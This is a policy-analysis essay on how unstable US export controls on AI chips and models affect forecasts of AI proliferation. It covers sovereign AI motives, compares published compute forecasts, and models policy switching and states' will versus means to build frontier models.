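The draft matters for open weights mainly because it would give officials an established way to delay or refuse releases. Beijing has good reasons not to use it much, since open models win Chinese companies foreign users and give other countries a reason to resist American pressure. But those reasons would weaken if a Chinese model became the best in the world or could be misused to do serious damage.

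A careful government would keep models from more than one country. If Washington and Beijing each had a 20% chance of stopping new open releases in a given year, and decided independently, the chance of both stopping that year would be 4%. In practice the decisions would be linked, because a new ability to carry out cyberattacks could alarm both governments at once. That concern was behind the June order. Mistral offers a European alternative, but its models are well behind the frontier.

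### Reasons that have nothing to do with Washington

Governments fund AI for reasons besides fear of American policy. Chavez lists six reasons that recur across national projects. Three concern dependence on foreigners: their legal power over sensitive data, interruptions to important services, and reliance on a single supplier. Even a perfectly steady American policy would not remove the other three, which are economic development, compliance with domestic law, and preserving the country's language and culture.

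The Swiss trained their own model, Apertus, from scratch because of language and confidentiality. It is far behind the frontier, but the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents and got better results than with one of Meta's Llama models. Industry matters more in Japan, where the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI is developing its own model, Sawara, after years of adapting and combining foreign ones. Sakana's chief executive says the main purpose is to make Japanese manufacturing more competitive. South Korea has a model for shipbuilding and Taiwan has one for finance.

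Prestige is harder to measure, but it probably affects how high governments aim. South Korea, for example, wants to become a top-three AI power. A country that wanted only reliable services would have little reason to care about its rank.

Companies that sell chips and data centres encourage these efforts. Nvidia's chief executive began telling governments several years ago that every country needed its own AI, and in August 2025 the company expected more than $20 billion of revenue from sovereign AI that financial year. The CNAS index takes its account of the sovereign purpose of Abu Dhabi's cloud from two suppliers, citing Oracle and an Nvidia blog. A government that believes its data centre makes it independent may have got that idea from the company that sold it the equipment.

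Evidence also suggests that worries about US policy are real. When the US Commerce Department asked American companies for advice on its AI export programme, several said the programme should address what happens if the US government disrupts or withdraws access. These companies want to sell American technology, so they had no obvious reason to invent this concern. CNAS also finds that more countries are training models from scratch because they fear losing foreign suppliers. The number of such models has roughly doubled each year, though about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, a fortieth of K3's size.

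Infrastructure made up 80% of new government AI projects in the first half of 2026, up from 62% in the previous six months, and only 5% were to build datasets. A government that mainly wants AI in its own language can adapt an open model on rented computers for relatively little money, so language can't be the main reason for the recent growth. Fear of a cut-off could explain the shift towards infrastructure, but so could industrial policy or successful marketing by Nvidia.

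Few countries have avoided Nvidia, but that doesn't show they trust Washington, because hardly any other company can supply good chips in large numbers. Huawei can't meet demand even in China. South Korea's frontier project is easier to interpret as a hedge, because the country already had several models suited to its own language and industries, and its officials cited the June order as a reason to build a better one.

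## What does this mean for forecasts of AI proliferation?

AI proliferation is the spread of frontier AI capability to more countries. Unstable US export policy probably makes more governments want their own frontier models, but it should have much less effect on how many get them, because few can obtain the chips and money. Most published forecasts can't show the effect of this instability, since they either hold US export policy fixed or compare one steady policy with another.

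### Four things a forecast could count

A forecast that AI will "spread" could be about any of four quantities, and one event can raise some of them while lowering others.

| Quantity | What the forecaster must decide first | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| States training models at the frontier | How far behind a model may be, and whether it may use foreign chips | One if no lag is allowed; two if a lag of about a year is |
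| Lag of the next-best state | Which tests to use | 7 months on average since 2023, by Epoch AI's index |
| Share of world compute beyond US control | Whether location, ownership or the chip's designer decides control | About 28% by location; a few percent by designer |
| States able to run near-frontier models | How many people the model must serve | Probably dozens |

When a Chinese company publishes a strong model, dozens of states become able to run it, but no more of them can train one. Much of the reaction to the June 2026 order likewise expanded access to models rather than the ability to train them. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes three releases as responses to the order. The Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2 the next day, the city of Rio de Janeiro published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen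 a day later, and Japan's Sakana advertised a model as free of export-control risk. Training a large model takes longer than a day or two, so the order can have affected only the timing and marketing of the first two. Rio's model also shows that a city can adapt a good Chinese model while being far from able to train one.

Joint projects also make proliferation harder to count. If the European Union, Canada and Australia trained a frontier model together, a forecaster could count one new project or 29 new states. Both counts are defensible, but the forecast can't be scored unless the forecaster specifies which one it uses.

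### What existing forecasts assume

The best-known compute forecast belongs to *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over much of AI research within about two years. Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) projects how much computing power each region will have. *Why America Wins*, from the same group, the AI Futures Project, replies to critics. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* supports a later scenario in which Europe falls behind. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, and Anthropic's *2028* (2026) compare policies.

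| Forecast | Main numbers | US policy |
|---|---|---|
| Dean | China stays near 12% of world compute to the end of 2027; other countries' ownership falls from 9% to 5% | Fixed, with controls poorly enforced |
| AI Futures Project | US 75%, China 15%, others 10% to 2027; China 3–6 months behind through 2028 | Fixed to 2027, then weak or strict enforcement |
| Epoch AI | Huawei makes just under 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 without foreign memory | Fixed, with separate cases for foreign memory |
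| Europe 2031 | In 2031, US just under 70%, China 15%, Europe 5%, others 11% | Fixed, since most announced data centres get built |
| IFP | US gets 21–49 times as much new compute as China in 2026 without chip sales or smuggling, and 1.2–6.7 times with unlimited H200 sales | Nine export scenarios, each held for the year |
| Anthropic | US leads by 12–24 months in 2028, or by only a few | Tighter controls, or gaps left open |

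Dean's forecast that the world would have 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 has held up well so far, as Stanford HAI later put the total at 17.1 million. The reversals of 2025 don't seem to have slowed worldwide chip production, presumably because American companies were willing to buy the chips that China couldn't.

The forecasts disagree far more about other countries than about the United States and China. According to Europe 2031, the AI Futures Project now assumes that these other countries had about 2% of AI compute in 2026 and will have almost none by the end of the decade. Europe 2031 expects them to have about 16% in 2031. The forecasts differ mainly because the AI Futures Project assumes the whole Western supply will be in the United States, while Europe 2031 adds up announced data centres elsewhere. Those data centres would need American chips, so the higher forecast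 depends on Washington continuing to license the chips. Even then, a good part of the 16% would be under some American control.

A country's measured share of world compute also depends on the unit. China has about 11% of world compute when Europe 2031 measures it by electricity use, but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips need more power for the same work.

The AI Futures Project forecast a short Chinese lag despite a fivefold American advantage in compute because it assumed that China would start pooling its chips in 2026, until a single national project had 10% of the world's compute. The leading American company would have 15–20%. But in late 2026 China's main developers were still separate companies competing for scarce chips. If they stay separate, the same reasoning implies a longer lag.

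IFP's scenarios, by contrast, went wrong because they treated US permission as the main limit on H200 sales. IFP noted that Beijing had not restricted the chip, and it expected Chinese companies to buy many of them. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* similarly calculated that sales at the US cap of 890,000 chips would raise China's processing power by more than 250% over its projected 2026 baseline. Washington gave permission, but Beijing kept most of the chips out, and Nvidia's sales in the quarter to 25 October were only about a tenth of the cap. Forecasts of Chinese compute therefore have to include Beijing's import policy as well as Washington's export policy.

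Sales to China can also reduce supply elsewhere. IFP estimated in 2026 that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, if the supply of memory is fixed. At that ratio, the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November may have delayed 450,000 better chips for buyers in other countries while adding almost nothing to China's compute.

Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter controls, so its two scenarios are partly advocacy, but the range they cover is still plausible. In CFR's podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* (2026), McGuire argues that a chip shortage does more damage as frontier models need more chips, and discusses a possible lead of 18 to 24 months. In Anthropic's optimistic scenario, most of the world also relies on American AI. Four weeks after Anthropic published the scenario, Washington cut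 off everyone outside the United States from the company's best models, which neither scenario had allowed for.

### Modelling a policy that switches

Forecasters could model policy as switching between a few regimes, which for a given buyer might be open sales, sales under licence and a complete cut-off. They would need to estimate how long each regime tends to last, which regime follows it, and how each one affects the quantity being forecast. They could then simulate thousands of policy paths to show the range of outcomes.

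The six-month median duration given earlier would make such a model switch too often, because it covers only policies that have ended. A better estimate also counts the time that surviving policies have lasted so far. The seven policies that ended lasted about 58 months in total, and the others have lasted about 110, so one policy has ended for every 24 months in force. At that rate, a given policy has roughly a 40% chance of ending within a year. For policies that began in April 2025 or later, the chance is nearly 60%.

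Suppose there is a 40% chance at the end of each year that a buyer with access to American chips loses it, and the same chance that a buyer without access gains it. Over five years, including this one, a buyer who has access now can expect about 3.1 years of access, and a buyer who is cut off now can expect about 1.9. A forecaster who assumed that current policy would last would predict five years for the first buyer and none for the second.

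The timing of the closed years also matters, even when their number is the same. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* finds that total computing capacity from AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a country that has 3% of the world's AI compute and buys 3% of new chips whenever it can would end up with 2.4% of the total if it were cut off for a year and then had access for a year. If it had access first and were cut off in the second year, it would end up with 0.9%.

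The difference arises because, at any given time, most of the world's AI chips are recent. A forecast of compute shares at the end of 2030 should therefore depend much more on policy in 2029 and 2030 than on policy in 2027. Chip factories, however, tend to outlast the export closure that led to their construction. An early closure could therefore give a country a chip industry even if it had little effect on the country's share of compute by 2030.

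The durations are weak evidence for a model because there are only about a dozen, many overlap, and one decision in Washington can end several policies at once. Emergency orders also follow quite a different pattern from published rules. About two weeks into the June 2026 order, the prediction market Polymarket gave a 30% chance that American customers would have Fable 5 back by 1 July, according to *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*. The 40% yearly rate would have implied less than 1%. Fable 5 came back on 1 July. Emergency orders therefore need their own rate, but so far there is only one order to estimate it from.

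### Did the June order start a race among many states?

Several people argued in June that the order would lead other countries to build frontier AI. TechnoLlama's blog post *Fable and the impending AI Cold War* predicts that other states will decide they need their own. On the forum LessWrong, a user called "all in this together" outlined a low-confidence scenario in which Washington goes on to reserve every top model for Americans. Europe would then have to depend on China or make an all-out push of its own, helped by researchers leaving the United States. In philipreal's LessWrong thread on the order, one commenter worried that it would slow American AI while driving foreign developers to more open countries.

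A race among many states would require governments to conclude that American models are unreliable, find the money, chips and researchers to build their own, and finish before the frontier moves out of reach. The order clearly made governments more likely to reach that conclusion. South Korea has since found some money, but far too little to match the leading American developers.

*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) gives the fullest account of what building an independent frontier model would take. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that if frontier AI is decisive and American policy stays this volatile, a country can protect itself only by having its own frontier model. No middle power could afford one alone. The likely core of a coalition would be the EU, Canada and Australia, and the project would cost roughly $500 billion over four years. More than half would go on about three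 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips and the data centres to hold them, and about $65 billion on staff, many of them hired from American companies. Another $80 billion would go on measures to maintain voters' support, such as cheaper electricity. If all went well, the project might deploy a frontier model within two years of launch.

That may be optimistic. The data centres would draw 5–6 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, so after four years the coalition would have about half of what one competitor plans to have next year. Leicht responds that the project would have few customers at first and could spend more of its compute on research. It would still need American chips and, at first, American coding agents, and Washington could withhold both. The coalition's main defence would be to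 threaten to withhold Dutch lithography machines and other inputs in return. In an interview with Reed (2026), Leicht said that the project probably won't happen.

Oxford's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) finds that Europe and other mid-sized economies could probably pool enough compute to produce frontier models within a few years, but that keeping up with the frontier would take much more investment. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion this year, much of it on AI infrastructure, and that no coalition could approach that. These positions are compatible because a coalition might catch up once and then fall behind again. Forecasters should therefore specify whether a state must only reach the frontier or also stay there.

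Most governments also have cheaper options than building their own frontier models. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), a memo from a workshop held five days after the order, reports that experts widely see complete self-sufficiency as unfeasible. They expect countries to seek guaranteed access to foreign models and keep some domestic capacity in reserve. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that Europe will negotiate for access rights and that Washington will offer its partners different versions of the same models. If allies can bargain for a better version, they have less reason to spend hundreds of billions of dollars building their own models.

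Sudden restrictions might also slow progress at the frontier. Policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), notes that developers recoup much of a frontier model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If governments often block sales during those months, American companies will have less money for the next model. Other countries' lag could then shrink even if their models improve no faster, although developers who learn by copying American models would slow down too.

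Leicht dismisses the compromise of building a "fast follower", a developer that stays a few months behind the leaders. Leicht argues that a fast follower wouldn't help if Washington cut off access to frontier models, and that importing American models is cheaper if access stays open. But Leicht overlooks actual policy, under which access comes and goes. During the 19 days that Fable 5 was unavailable, a model a few months behind the frontier would have been a good replacement for most work. Unstable policy gives countries a stronger reason to build fast followers than permanently open or permanently closed access would, so it may produce more of them without any more states reaching the frontier.

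### Separating will from means

A state gets independent frontier AI only if it tries and then succeeds, so a forecaster can estimate the chance that it tries and the chance that it succeeds if it tries, then multiply them. Instability tends to raise the first chance by giving governments a reason to try, and to lower the second by interrupting chip deliveries and scaring off private investors.

The numbers below are invented to show how this works. Each cell gives the chance under steady policy, then under unstable policy.

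| State | Tries | Succeeds if it tries | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak means | 0.30 → 0.60 | 0.10 → 0.06 | 0.030 → 0.036 |
| Strong means, undecided | 0.30 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.45 | 0.150 → 0.270 |
| Strong means, already committed | 0.95 → 1.00 | 0.50 → 0.45 | 0.475 → 0.450 |

Instability doubles the weak state's chance of trying, but barely changes its overall chance of success. That overall chance rises by 12 percentage points for the undecided state with strong means, because it makes some of the inputs itself and unreliable supply hurts it less. The committed state was going to try anyway, so instability only makes it less likely to succeed. China is closest to the committed state, while Japan, South Korea and the EU as a bloc are the best candidates for the undecided state with strong means.

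In a hypothetical world with ten weak states, two undecided ones and one committed one, the expected number that succeed rises from about 1.08 to 1.35, and the two undecided states account for nearly nine-tenths of the increase. Forecasters should therefore focus mostly on the few states that could plausibly succeed but haven't decided to try. The number of governments that have announced a sovereign AI strategy is much less informative. Forecasts should also include a wide range around 1.35, since a single American decision to withhold chips could cause several projects to fail at once.

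The means to develop frontier AI are also unusually hard to acquire. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the AI supply chain with the goods that nuclear exporters control. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. A government turned away by one nuclear supplier could often try another, but ASML is the only supplier of advanced lithography machines.

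The estimate in the table most open to challenge is how much instability lowers a state's chance of success. If instability halved the weak state's chance, to 0.05, this would cancel out the doubling of its will, and any larger cut would make proliferation less likely. A few weeks without access to a model would do little harm to a training project, but a year without new chips could easily halve its chance of success.

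### How long would a five-year hedge stay useful?

Even a successful project may arrive too late to be much use. Europe 2031 estimates that the world had about 30 gigawatts of AI data centres at the start of 2026 and will have about 370 in 2031. A one-gigawatt site would have been 3.3% of the total in 2026 but would be 0.27% in 2031. A government that wants 3% of world compute in 2031 has to plan for about 11 gigawatts now.

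Chip designs also date quickly. Leading chips typically stay in frontier training for only about 3.9 years, so a design fixed at the start of a five-year factory build would be too old for frontier training before the factory opened. A design fixed two years before opening would have about 1.9 years of frontier use left. IFP expects chips' useful lives to shorten now that Nvidia releases a new generation roughly every year. If they fell to three years, that same design would have one year left. The factory could later make newer designs, but only if the country could keep improving its manufacturing process.

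In Reed's interview, Leicht expects a coalition project to cost about $100 billion more for every six months that governments wait. At that rate, a coalition that started in mid-2031 would need around $1.5 trillion.

How useful these hedges are therefore depends heavily on how fast AI advances, perhaps more than on anything the US government does. The AI Futures Project expects the decisive period to be 2027–28. Europe 2031 estimates that most of the extra capacity Europe could decide on in 2026 would come online in 2030 or 2031. If both are right, hedges started today will come too late for the decisive period. If progress is slower, they are worth much more, but the AI Futures Project thinks China would then be in a strong position. It expects China to make significant amounts of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if the US keeps enforcing its controls poorly, and in the late 2030s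 if enforcement becomes strict.

AI might shorten construction times too. Dean expects leading companies to automate the design of specialised chips in 2027, and newcomers could eventually do the same. But the leaders will have the best AI agents first, so faster research is more likely to widen the gap than to close it.

Cheaper hedges, such as a saved open-weight model, stay useful longer for tasks that don't need a frontier model. The Stanford memo finds that many governments have not worked out which of their tasks need one. Until they do, they can't tell whether they need a $500 billion project or a $650,000 cluster.

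### Signs that should move a forecast

| Sign | How the forecast should change |
|---|---|
| Several governments commit hundreds of billions of dollars that no member can withdraw | More states training at the frontier |
| South Korea's new model comes within a year of the leaders on private tests | More states training at the frontier |
| Washington cuts off another model without notice | More states trying, with little change in how many succeed |
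| Washington holds up chip deliveries to an ally for months | More states trying but a lower chance of success; less compute outside the United States |
| American companies stop selling their best coding agents to foreign AI developers | Fewer states at the frontier and a longer lag |
| Washington adopts binding rules on when it may cut off allies, with notice | Fewer states trying; more compute abroad, though still dependent on American chips |
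| BIS refuses most licences for data centres serving Chinese companies after 17 February 2027 | A longer Chinese lag |
| Beijing lets the H200s in Hong Kong into the mainland | A shorter Chinese lag |
| Huawei makes two million or more H100-equivalents in 2028 with only Chinese memory | A larger share of compute beyond US control |
| Beijing starts refusing to let companies publish their best models | Fewer states able to run near-frontier models; somewhat more trying to build their own |
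| Growth in frontier training compute falls from fivefold to twofold a year | More states at the frontier, because hedges stay useful for longer |

Announcements should change a forecast very little. The Stanford memo finds a large gap between governments' AI strategies and their ability to carry them out, and many of the projects lack clear funding or technical staff. Delivered chips are better evidence than signed agreements. The size of the largest cluster that one developer can use matters more than a country's total compute, since ten government data centres running separate services can't train a frontier model.
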